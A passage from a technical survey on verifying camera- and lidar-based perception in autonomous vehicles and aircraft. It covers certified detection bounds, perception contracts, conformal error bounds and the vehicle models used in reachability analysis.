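The exact bound helps a great deal and adds almost no computing time, because nearly all the time goes to the first step. The quality of the first step also matters, because neither IoU method proved a single box when plain interval propagation replaced CROWN. The permitted noise of 0.0004 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, it is about a tenth of one grey level in an ordinary image file, well below the noise of a real camera.

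Small objects are especially difficult. The true runway boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels. For a box of 8 × 8 pixels, an error of 2 pixels at each edge can reduce the IoU to 16/64 = 0.25, while the same error reduces it to 0.81 for the 40 × 40 box. Consistent with this, under a brightness change of 0.002, the network was unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway, and the lowest guaranteed IoU during the approach was 0.34. A car's detector has the same problem with distant pedestrians, so a single IoU threshold for all distances makes little sense. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance a detector should be stable and what threshold should apply.

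In the landing system Cohen and colleagues have in mind, a second network receives the part of the image around the box and finds the runway's four corners. Earlier work had verified a network for this task. Combining the two results, Cohen and colleagues find that the first network tolerates noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on all images, but the second, and therefore the whole system, tolerates only 10⁻⁸. They call this combination naive. Even 10⁻⁸ may be too high, because noise can move the predicted box and so change the crop that the second network receives, while the proof for that network covers only noise on a fixed crop.

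Formal verification is still mostly impractical for larger detectors. *LipSSD* (2026) cites work by Nirala and Sarkar, who used interval propagation to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 runway detector on 128 × 128 pixel crops, but describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) instead estimates the box errors of standard detectors, including YOLOv5-small, statistically.

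### Cameras and lidar together

Many self-driving cars combine camera images with lidar, which records the scene as a *point cloud*, a list of points in three dimensions. If the car ahead turns or brakes, both inputs change at once. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies object detectors against such changes. The certified property is that, for every turn angle or distance in a range, the detector reports the car ahead with a confidence of at least 0.8, or places its 3D box with an IoU above 0.5.

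COMMIT doesn't propagate sets through the network. It uses *median smoothing*, which runs the detector on many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the median of each output number. Small changes to the input can move this median only by a limited amount. Let M_x be the size of the change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and M_p the same for the points. Let σ_x and σ_p be the standard deviations of the noise, and let

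r = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)

After the change, the median of any output lies between the Φ(−r) and Φ(r) quantiles of the outputs before the change, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If r = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of the confidence scores was 0.85, the smoothed confidence cannot fall below 0.85.

Turning a car by 30° changes too many pixels for this to work in one step, so Huang and colleagues divide the range from −30° to 30° into 600 steps of 0.1° and run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step. The distances M_x and M_p then need to cover only the gap between neighbouring angles. To bound this gap, they assume that no angle within a step changes the input by more than the difference between the step's two ends. They checked this assumption on examples but did not prove it. It could fail if, for example,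 a reflection appears only at angles between the two ends.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. The percentiles come from random samples, so it holds with 95% confidence, and only if the assumption about the steps is true. It applies to the smoothed detector, not the original. Huang and colleagues consider it efficient to run a smoothed detector in the car, but *LipSSD* points out that the original version of median smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network for one detection. At 10 milliseconds per run, that would take 20 seconds unless many ran in parallel.

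In exchange, the certificate covers more of the detector's code, including the code that merges camera and lidar results and any NMS inside the detector, because sampling requires only the detector's inputs and outputs. The certificate applies to only one object, the car ahead, and uses the vehicle box with the highest confidence.

For the position of the box, COMMIT first bounds each coordinate, then separately computes a lower bound on the intersection and an upper bound on the union. This loses precision, as in two dimensions. Suppose the true box is a cube, the predicted centre and orientation are exact, and each predicted dimension is within 10% of the true one. COMMIT's formula gives an IoU of at least 0.729/1.331 = 0.55, although the exact minimum is 0.9³ = 0.73.

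Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each type of change and camera images of only 64 × 87 pixels. The table gives the share of scenes with a certificate for the whole range:

| Detector (sensors) | Turn up to 30°: confidence ≥ 0.8 | Turn up to 30°: IoU > 0.5 | Distance 10–15 m: confidence ≥ 0.8 | Distance 10–15 m: IoU > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
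| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros have different causes. For FocalsConv, a search found a turn angle with an IoU of 0.5 or less in every scene, so there was nothing to certify. For SECOND at changing distances, the same kind of search found no IoU of 0.5 or less in 80.7% of scenes, so the zero may only reflect loose bounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that detectors with both sensors are more robust than those with one. The table only partly supports this. CLOCs beat both single-sensor detectors on three of the four measures, but when the car ahead turned, the camera-only detector kept its confidence in more scenes than CLOCs did. FocalsConv did best on that measure, but when the distance changed, it did worse on confidence than the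 camera-only detector.

Bound propagation is also hard to apply to lidar detectors, because many of them first sort the points into a grid of cells, and the network's input jumps when a point crosses from one cell to the next. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) lists several studies that verify vehicles steered by lidar, but their networks have only a few fully connected layers. Most of the studies it lists on lane tracking from camera images either replace the perception network with an approximation (a perception contract or a simpler network) or use a formula for the images.

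### Verifying keypoints jointly

Some networks output a set of points instead of a box. Suppose a lane detector reports the sideways position of a lane marking 10 m and 30 m ahead, with errors e₁ and e₂ in metres. The error in the lane's direction is about (e₂ − e₁)/20 radians, so keeping it within 0.02 radians (about 1.1°) requires |e₂ − e₁| ≤ 0.4. A method that checks each point separately can guarantee this only by limiting each error to 0.2 m. It therefore rejects a detector that places both points 0.3 m too far to the left, even though the direction is correct.

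Luo and Liu verify all points together, for a network that finds 23 *keypoints*, such as wing tips, on a parked aeroplane. The network reads a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and outputs one *heatmap* per keypoint, which gives each pixel a score. Program code then takes the pixel with the highest score. The proof has three steps:

1. A verification tool computes a zonotope that contains every set of heatmaps the network can output for the permitted images.
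2. Linear inequalities describe which combinations of errors in all 23 keypoints are acceptable.
3. A solver searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose highest scores lie at positions that violate an inequality. If there are none, the property holds. If there are some, they may be spurious, so the result is "unknown".

The third step is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It starts with a yes-or-no variable for each pixel of each heatmap, 94,208 in total. Most pixels can never have the highest score, because some other pixel's lower bound is above their upper bound. Removing their variables leaves about 50 in the easier cases and an average of between 800 and 2,000 in the harder ones.

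The permitted images are all blends of one photograph and up to four altered copies, each with an object such as a person or a vehicle pasted in. This set includes half-transparent people, but not a person standing between two of the pasted positions. With four copies in which the objects didn't cover the aeroplane, Luo and Liu's joint method proved the property for 97% of images, compared with 53% for an earlier method that checks each keypoint separately. When they halved the error limit, the joint method proved 98% and the earlier one none. (The rates count only cases where the unaltered photograph already meets the limit.) At a tenth of the original limit, the joint method proved 7%, although random tests found no violation in 91%. When the objects covered part of the aeroplane, the joint method's rate at the original limit fell to 52%, and its average time rose from 36 to 231 seconds.

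This proof covers the step that takes the highest score, which is unusual, but not the later program that computes the aeroplane's position and orientation from the keypoints. Luo and Liu start with limits on that program's result, 10° of rotation and 4 to 20 m of distance depending on the direction. They convert these to keypoint limits with a linear approximation, so a proof about the keypoints doesn't strictly guarantee the position.

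### Semantic segmentation

A *semantic segmentation* network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. It needs no NMS, and the proof can cover the choice of the highest-scoring class just as it does for a classifier. But the large number of outputs makes the proof slow. With ten classes, a proof for one pixel compares the correct class with nine others, so a 64 × 64 image requires 36,864 comparisons and a full-HD image 18.7 million. If each comparison requires solving a linear program that takes a hundredth of a second, the full-HD image takes about 52 hours, plus the time to propagate the set through the network.

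The star-set tool NNV supports the special layers of these networks. The *transposed convolution* enlarges a small grid to the size of the image. It is affine, so star sets represent it exactly. *Max-unpooling* puts each value back where an earlier max-pooling layer found it, and that position may be uncertain. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *NNV3* that exact verification does not work for high-dimensional segmentation. For such networks they use NNV's statistical method, which runs the network on sampled inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The method's computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on the network's architecture. They describe its use on lung X-rays, not road scenes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) also applies a probabilistic analysis to segmentation.

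Reporting such a result as the share of pixels whose class provably stays the same can be misleading for a car. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian who is 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide covers about 42 × 12 pixels at a distance of 40 m. That is 0.03% of a full-HD image, so a proof for 99.9% of the pixels could leave out the whole pedestrian. It would be more useful to prove a property of the pixels that matter, for example that most of those 500 pixels keep the class "pedestrian".

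## Bounding perception error when images cannot be modelled

Every way of describing a set of images leaves out much of what a real camera records, so the alternative is to treat the camera and the network as one unknown component that turns the true state x into the estimate y. Engineers drive the car, or a simulated one, and record y alongside the true value g(x), which comes from the simulator or a more accurate sensor. They use the recorded errors e = y − g(x) to bound the perception error. Because this bound comes from samples, it can't be certain the way a bound on a ReLU network can.

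### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the network is allowed to give in that state. Mitra and colleagues check two properties separately. *Conformance* means that the network's estimates lie in M(x), and *correctness* means that the car stays safe as long as they do. Older verification tools can prove correctness by replacing the camera and the network with M.

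For the toy car, the contract |y − d| ≤ 7 is enough, but so is the much weaker contract that y ≤ 35 whenever d ≤ 28. While the obstacle is more than 28 m away, the car can safely miss another braking command, so any estimate is acceptable. For example, the network could output 5 m or 500 m when the true distance is 50 m. Mitra and colleagues note that a single error bound for all states works in fairly constant surroundings but is too restrictive when conditions vary more.

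A contract also depends on the conditions, since the same network may satisfy it by day and violate it at night. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to correct perception while the vehicle is running. It defines a contract for a chosen part of the environment and an *invariant set*, a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once inside.

Network verifiers can't prove conformance. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) argues that proving anything mathematically about the camera function makes no sense, because nobody knows everything the function depends on. The paper therefore proves correctness but only measures conformance.

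Their main example is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a 512 × 256 pixel image, and ordinary code computes the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The controller combines these two numbers into a steering angle. The car must stay within 2 m of the lane centre. For offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15° to either side, Hsieh and colleagues construct the contract as follows:

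1. Divide the states into cells, for example of 0.3 m by 3°.
2. For each cell, collect at least 300 simulated images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. Run the network on them and fit a linear function that predicts the typical estimate from the true offset and heading. This captures any systematic bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left.
3. Find the smallest distance, over all states in the cell, between this typical estimate and an unsafe one. An estimate is unsafe here if the resulting steering makes the tracking error, a combined measure of offset and heading, grow in the next step.
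4. Let M(x) be a disc around the typical estimate, with a radius just below that distance.

The disc is therefore the largest safe one of its kind, rather than the smallest one that contains the data. Hsieh and colleagues used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm the disc's safety on code for the controller and vehicle model. They then measured how often the network's estimates for test images fell inside the disc.

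With the finest division, into 160 cells, this share exceeded 90% in several cells but was low in a band of cells that included those around the lane centre. Around the lane centre, the tracking error is already close to zero, so almost any mistake in the estimate makes it grow, and the disc shrinks to almost nothing. In the rest of the band, offset and heading partly cancel in the tracking error. When Hsieh and colleagues defined the tracking error differently, the low shares moved to other cells, which supports their explanation that the requirement causes the low shares, not the network.

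Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap at the lane centre less of a problem because a centred car is where it should be. But a car with a good lane-keeping system spends most of its time there, and the proof doesn't apply to estimates outside the disc. A requirement that allowed small tracking errors to grow, up to a fixed limit, should help.

Even a share of 90% means that, at ten images per second, an average of one estimate per second falls outside the contract. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and conditions evenly, and these don't occur evenly in real driving. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calls M an "approximate" abstraction because it isn't guaranteed to contain every estimate. He also accounts for the limited number of test images, and reports that in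 parts of the state space the share exceeds 90% with a probability of at least 0.9.

The share rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads, so a contract is easier to satisfy in a narrower range of conditions. Engineers can use this to find an operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and shrinks it until the contract passes both steps. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied such an approach to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and identified conditions that could make the flight unsafe, such as a low sun.

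### Confusion matrices

A contract treats every estimate in M(x) as equally possible. A *confusion matrix* also counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses these counts for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. The analysis sorts headings into three classes and sideways positions into five. Of 7,035 images with a true heading in class 0, the network put 4,748 in class 0, 2,139 in class 1 and 148 in class 2. When the true heading is in class 0, the analysis therefore replaces the camera and the network with a random choice of class 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.

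Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, these probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway within a given number of steps, which a contract does not provide. Because the counts come from a limited number of images, the study also computes confidence intervals for this probability.

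The calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. If each step has a 10% chance of a wrong estimate, five wrong estimates in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000. But a shadow across the taxiway may cause errors for as long as it is in view, and then five errors in a row could be nearly as likely as one. The true risk may therefore be much higher than the calculated risk.

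### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to calculate a bound on a new error that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record 199 approaches of the toy car to an obstacle and score each one by its largest overestimate of the distance. They want a bound that the next approach's score will exceed with a probability of at most 5%.

If the next approach is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 200 scores. The probability that it is no larger than the 190th smallest recorded score is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%. If that recorded score is 4.2 m, which is below the 7 m the toy car can tolerate, the car stops in time with a probability of at least 95%.

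For N recorded scores and a failure allowance α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than N, the bound is infinite. An allowance of 5% therefore requires at least 19 recorded approaches.

The rule assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the scores, including the new one, are equally likely to occur in any order. It requires no knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) recommends conformal prediction for road vehicles partly because it works with any black-box model. The paper notes that the computing time of reachability analysis, by contrast, typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

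Successive images from one drive are not exchangeable with images from a new drive, because a network that misjudges the distance in one image will probably misjudge it in the next. Each approach therefore has a single score, even if the drive produces ten thousand images.

A bound on the largest error in a whole drive may be far too loose for most of it. Engineers could instead calculate a separate bound for each time step, but *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that this isn't enough for a guarantee about the whole drive, because errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. The *union bound* provides that guarantee by adding up the steps' failure probabilities. If a total failure probability of 5% is split equally over 50 time steps, each step is allowed 0.1%.

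An allowance of 0.1% per step requires at least 999 drives for any finite bound, so the 199 approaches would not be enough. With exactly 999 drives, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there. The union bound is also too conservative if errors occur together. If the same drives exceed the bounds at all 50 steps, only 0.1% of drives fail, while the union bound allows for 5%.

A 2024 method by Cleaveland and colleagues avoids the union bound by multiplying the error at each time step by a weight and scoring each drive by its largest weighted error. The weights come from a separate set of drives and allow looser bounds at times when errors are usually larger.

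### Bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the car's position and speed than on how long it has been driving. Camera images blur when the car is moving fast, and lidar beams may reflect badly near a particular corner, which the car reaches at different times on different drives. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calculates a separate error bound for each.

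A drive's score for a region is the largest perception error while the car is in that region. The quantile rule then gives the region's bound. If region i has a failure allowance αᵢ and the allowances add up to α, the union bound guarantees that a drive stays within all the regions' bounds with probability at least 1 − α. This divides α among a handful of regions instead of 50 time steps. With five regions and an allowance of 1% each, 99 drives are enough for a finite bound in each region.

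Waite and colleagues give every region the same allowance, while Geng and colleagues later let the allowances differ. With 199 drives, an allowance of 1% makes the 198th smallest score the bound. If one region has a few very large errors, it could receive 3% and the other four regions 0.5% each. Its bound would drop to the 194th smallest score, which excludes more of the large errors. The other regions would use the 199th, which would raise their bounds only slightly if their errors are all small.

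Geng and colleagues choose the regions and allowances with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and randomly changes the best candidates. It searches for small error bounds, especially in regions that the car visits often and early in the drive, because early errors have more time to grow. They have to use different drives to choose the regions than to calculate the bounds. Otherwise the regions would be tailored to the recorded errors, and a new drive would no longer be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

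A reachability tool then carries the bounds through the vehicle's motion. If the set of possible states overlaps two regions, the tool splits the analysis into two branches, one for each error bound. It also branches when the estimate could lead to different commands. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so Geng and colleagues set a limit. When the tool exceeds it, a clustering method groups branches whose sets have nearby midpoints, and the tool encloses each group in a single larger set. The larger sets are still sound, but they add impossible states.

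Geng and colleagues compared their method with the time-based method of Cleaveland and colleagues on two systems, with a target of 95% for both:

- **Mountain car** is a simulated car with a weak engine that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates its position from 400 × 600 pixel grey images, to which Geng and colleagues added blur. The analysis covers 90 time steps.
- **The racing car** is a model of a one-tenth-scale car that takes a corner between walls. A network and a filter estimate its position and heading relative to a planned path from 21 lidar distances. The controller always steers as far as possible to one side or the other. The analysis covers 50 steps, or five seconds.

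The table shows the variant of each method with the smallest reachable sets. For mountain car, the size is the total width of the position intervals over all steps. For the racing car, it is the total area of the sets. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test drives that stayed within the error bounds.

| System and method | Size of the sets | Verification time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, seven regions | 4.360 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
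| Mountain car, time-based | 5.508 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 196 hours | 94.6% |

For mountain car, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, though, the sets were much larger than those of the time-based method.

Geng and colleagues describe the sets as significantly smaller in both studies, but for the racing car the difference was only 0.5%. Of the twelve variants they tried on the car, one beat the best time-based result and one equalled it. The benefit is clearer in the distance to the walls. With more than two dividing lines between regions, the state-dependent method always proved that the car stays at least 20 cm from the walls, which the time-based method never quite did. The state-dependent bounds also covered more drives than required, probably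 because the union bound over regions is conservative.

Limiting the branches made verifying the racing car much faster. With at most 500 branches per step, verifying five seconds of driving took 336 hours and proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved the same distance. With at most 25, it took 49 hours but proved only 9 cm.

### What "with probability 95%" covers

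The 95% applies to a random new drive under the same conditions as the recorded ones, not separately to every starting position or kind of weather. If 4% of drives take place at night and the network's error exceeds the bound on every one of them, the overall guarantee can still hold. The 95% is also an average over the possible sets of recorded drives. With 199 drives, the actual rate for one particular set could easily be 93% or 97%.

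The proof doesn't cover a drive that exceeds the bound, but such a drive may still end without a collision. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on the probability of a collision, though a very high one for road traffic. Over 20 consecutive five-second manoeuvres, each with a 5% allowance, the union bound on the failure probability reaches 100%, so the guarantee is meaningless after less than two minutes. Reducing the allowance to one in a million per drive would require at least 999,999 recorded drives. Road testing also requires a lot of data. Hsieh cites an estimate that it would take about 8.8 billion miles to show that autonomous cars match human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

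If engineers have recordings of the complete system, they could apply the quantile rule directly to the closest distance between the car and the wall in each drive, which would give a 95% guarantee without any reachability analysis. The analysis adds a proof that the car is safe for every starting state and every sequence of errors within the bounds, including combinations that never occurred in the recordings. It also shows how large an error the car can tolerate, and that limit still holds when the network or the weather changes.

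The probability itself no longer holds after such changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. In bright images, the network recognised one common state correctly 964 times and mistook it for one of three others 92 times. In dark images, it was right 499 times and made these mistakes 648 times, so a bound from bright images is of little use in the dark. If one new drive in five takes place in conditions missing from the recordings, a 95% guarantee can fall to 76%.

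Geng and colleagues trained the network on clear images, so they present their blurred images as a test of such a shift. But they also calculated the error bounds from blurred images. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a network in conditions it wasn't trained for, given recordings from those conditions. It doesn't test what happens when conditions change after engineers calculate the bounds.

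A new controller also invalidates the guarantee, even if the network stays the same. If the new controller brakes later, for example, the car approaches obstacles at higher speed and its images blur more. State-dependent bounds don't fully solve this, because the car may now spend longer in a region or visit a different part of it. Waite and colleagues assume that all recordings come from the controller they want to verify, and leave other cases to future work.

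The main defence of these methods is that a worst-case bound on the perception error may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. This is fair, because for a real camera on a real road, nobody can replace the 95% bound with one that holds with certainty. But it justifies only a claim about drives like the recorded ones.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

The bounds that a verifier computes for a stated set of images hold for every image in the set, however rare, including one that an attacker has chosen. If a proof covers every possible sticker at one place on a photographed stop sign, it doesn't matter how likely each sticker is. A conformal bound gives no protection against such an attacker, because the attacker doesn't choose stickers at random from the recorded drives.

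A conformal bound can account for rain, dirt and unusual vehicles without anyone having to describe them, as long as they occur as often in the recordings as on later drives.

The two kinds of bound can also be combined. For each recorded image, a verifier can bound the network's largest error over all images in a small pixel box around it. If the score of a drive is the largest of these bounds, the quantile rule gives an error bound for the next drive that covers both ordinary variation between drives and deliberate changes within the pixel box to any or all of its images. However, this assumes that the changes don't affect the car's path. In a closed loop they may, because a different estimate can lead to a different command and take the car to places where the camera records different images.

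## Modelling the vehicle

A bound on the perception error does not by itself bound where the car ends up. The toy car tolerates an error of 7 m only because its brakes, which reduce its speed by 0.8 m/s in each step, stop it within 26 m. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, it needs 51 m. The controller brakes only when the estimated distance is 35 m or less, so the car then hits the obstacle even if every estimate is exact.

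The vehicle model f has to be simple enough for a reachability tool and still cover everything the real car does. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares formal methods with simulation and road tests, and rates the models used in formal methods as the least realistic because detailed models take too long to analyze. The usual compromise is a simple set of equations plus a bounded disturbance that represents everything the equations leave out.

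### From a point mass to a car with tyres

In the equations below, a dot marks a rate of change and two dots mark the rate of change of that rate. The simplest model treats the car as a point at position (s_x, s_y):

s̈_x = a_x, s̈_y = a_y, with a_x² + a_y² ≤ a_max²

Here a_max is the largest acceleration that the tyres can produce in any direction. After t seconds, the car must be within ½ a_max t² of where it would have been at constant velocity. For a_max = 7 m/s², this distance is 3.5 m after one second and 14 m after two.

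In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan use this *point-mass model* for other road users, whose mass and tyres are unknown. The model allows impossible movements, such as a parked car sliding sideways, but these only enlarge the reachable set. To keep the set from filling the whole road, Althoff and Dolan assume that other drivers obey certain traffic rules, such as staying on the road, and drop a rule for any driver who breaks it. The model is less useful for the self-driving car itself because it doesn't include the steering angle that the car's controller outputs.

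The *kinematic single-track model* includes steering. It merges the two wheels of each axle into one, as on a bicycle, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points:

- ṡ_x = v cos ψ
- ṡ_y = v sin ψ
- ψ̇ = v tan δ / L

The position is now measured at the rear axle, ψ is the car's heading, δ is the angle of the front wheel and L is the distance between the axles. The car follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. With L = 2.8 m and δ = 0.05 rad (about 3°), the radius is 56 m at any speed.

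This is a good approximation in slow driving but fails at high lateral acceleration. The turn requires a lateral acceleration of v² divided by the radius, which is 1 m/s² at 7.5 m/s and 7.1 m/s² at 20 m/s. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the tightest circle the car can follow at 20 m/s has a radius of 80 m. One second into the turn, the real car is about 1 m further to the outside than the model predicts.

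The *dynamic single-track model* accounts for this by calculating the sideways forces on the tyres. A tyre produces such a force only if it moves in a slightly different direction from the one it points in. The difference is its *slip angle*, α. For small angles, the equations are:

- front slip angle: α_f = δ − β − l_f ψ̇ / v
- rear slip angle: α_r = −β + l_r ψ̇ / v
- sideways motion: m v (β̇ + ψ̇) = F_f + F_r
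- rotation: I ψ̈ = l_f F_f − l_r F_r

Here β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r, m is the mass, and I is the car's resistance to being turned.

The model still needs a formula for the forces F_f and F_r. The linear one is F = Cα, where C is the cornering stiffness. A real tyre's force levels off as the slip angle grows, because it can't exceed roughly the friction coefficient times the load. A common formula for this, a simple version of Pacejka's "magic formula", is

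F = D sin(c arctan(bα))

where D is the largest possible force, and b and c determine the shape of the curve. The table compares the two formulas for the front axle of the car that Althoff and Dolan tested, a Cadillac SRX with C = 108,000 N/rad and a front-axle load of about 12,000 N. It assumes c = 1.3, the same stiffness on both surfaces, and friction coefficients of 1 on a dry road and 0.3 on snow.

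| Slip angle | Linear | Saturating, dry road | Saturating, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 rad (1.1°) | 2,200 N | 2,100 N | 1,900 N |
| 0.1 rad (5.7°) | 10,800 N | 8,500 N | 3,600 N |
| 0.2 rad (11.5°) | 21,600 N | 11,300 N | 3,500 N |

Althoff and Dolan use the linear formula. Their test drives reached a lateral acceleration of at most 2 m/s², which needs a front slip angle of only about 0.02 rad, so the error was small. In a hard evasive manoeuvre on snow, the linear formula could predict three times the real force. The reachable set would then be in the wrong place, and a proof based on it would not hold for the real car.

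### Where the equations stop matching the car

The dynamic model fails at very low speed because the formulas for the slip angles divide by v. An uncertainty of 0.01 rad/s in the yaw rate ψ̇ changes the Cadillac's front slip angle by less than 0.001 rad at 20 m/s, but by 0.13 rad at 0.1 m/s. The linear formula converts 0.13 rad to a force of 14,000 N, more than the weight on the axle. If the set of possible speeds includes zero, as it does for any plan that ends with the car at a standstill, the bound is infinite.

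A common remedy is to switch to the kinematic model below a few metres per second, but this makes the model *hybrid*, meaning it has several sets of equations and rules for switching between them. Suppose the switch is at 3 m/s, the speed is uncertain by 0.2 m/s either way and the car brakes at 4 m/s². For a tenth of a second, some possible states are above the switching speed and others are below it, so the analysis has to branch, as it does when an estimate could lead to different commands. Gear changes and anti-lock brakes cause the same problem.

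Friction and load change between drives, and sometimes during one. Four passengers and luggage, together weighing 400 kg, would add 18% to the Cadillac's mass and, with the same braking force, 18% to its stopping distance. Friction inside the brakes also varies. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests with a single brake disc and set of pads on a test bench, varying the temperature, spraying water on the brake or letting it corrode for several days. When they fitted one model without uncertainty to six of these tests, its mean squared error for the braking torque was 2.4 to 6.6 times that of models fitted to each test separately.

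Brakes and steering also respond late. The hydraulic unit on the test bench did nothing for the first 0.14 s after a command, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2.8 m. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues model this delay by storing the last nine pressure values as extra state variables. In a cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the lag is gradual. The acceleration a follows the commanded acceleration a_c according to ȧ = −2a + 2a_c, apart from a small term for air drag. If the controller commands 8 m/s² of braking at 20 m/s, this lag increases the stopping distance from 25 to 34 m. A model without the lag would underestimate the stopping distance by more than the largest perception error that the toy car can tolerate.

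### Enclosing the nonlinear terms

Reachability tools handle linear equations well, because a linear equation turns one zonotope exactly into another. The vehicle models contain sines, cosines, products and divisions, so a tool replaces them with a linear approximation and adds a bound on the error, called the *remainder*.

For a car that drives nearly straight ahead, the approximation of v cos ψ is simply v. Taylor's theorem gives

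cos ψ = 1 − ½ψ² cos ξ

for some ξ between 0 and ψ. The cosine of ξ is at most 1, so replacing cos ψ by 1 overstates the forward speed by at most ½vψ². At 20 m/s, this is 0.004 m/s if the heading stays within 0.02 rad of straight ahead, and 0.4 m/s if it stays within 0.2 rad. A set that is ten times as wide therefore has a hundred times the error. The larger error then widens the set further in the next step, so a loose bound on the heading can ruin the analysis within a few seconds. Splitting the wide range into ten parts, each with its own approximation, brings the error back down to 0.004 m/s but requires ten times as many sets.

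The remainder depends on the states that the car can reach during a time step, and those states depend in turn on the remainder. Althoff and Dolan solve this circular problem with a guess. For each time step of 0.01 s, the program does the following:

1. Take the remainder from the previous step, enlarge it by a factor of 1.8 and use it as the guess.
2. Move the set to the end of the time step with the linear equations.
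3. Enclose the sets at the start and end in one convex set. Enlarge it to allow for curved paths between them, for disturbances and for the guessed remainder.
4. Calculate the actual remainder over this enlarged set with interval arithmetic. If it lies within the guess, the set is valid.

The check works because the car could leave the set only if the error first exceeded the guess, and no state in the set causes such an error. If the check fails, the program stops and reports the manoeuvre as unsafe. It could retry with a larger guess, but then the computation time would be unknown in advance. The third step is necessary because a collision can happen between two time points. At 20 m/s, the car moves 20 cm in 0.01 s.

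A *Taylor model* keeps more of the function. It consists of a polynomial plus an interval that together enclose the function over a domain. Write the heading as ψ = 0.2r, with r between −1 and 1. At 20 m/s, the forward speed then lies in

20 − 0.4r² + [0, 0.0013]

The linear approximation left an error of 0.4 m/s for the same headings. The Taylor model reduces this to 0.0013 m/s because its polynomial includes the quadratic term. The model also preserves the relationship between heading and speed. If the heading stays constant for one second, the distance travelled is 20 − 0.4r² metres, with an error of at most 1.3 mm, and later calculations can use this relationship.

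To follow a vehicle over time, a tool has to find polynomials that give the vehicle's state as a function of its starting state and time. It starts with a rough polynomial, inserts it into the equations of motion and integrates. Each repetition makes the polynomial correct to a higher power of time. The tool then adds a trial interval to the polynomial to form an enclosure, and integrates once more with rigorous bounds on everything it has left out. If the result lies inside the enclosure, the true motion does too.

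This precision takes a lot of computation. With seven state variables and time, a polynomial of degree 4 can have 495 terms for each state variable, and one of degree 6 can have 3,003. Tools therefore let the user limit the degree. JuliaReach, one of the tools Sasaki and colleagues describe, has separate limits for the degree in time and the degree in the starting state.

### The wrapping effect

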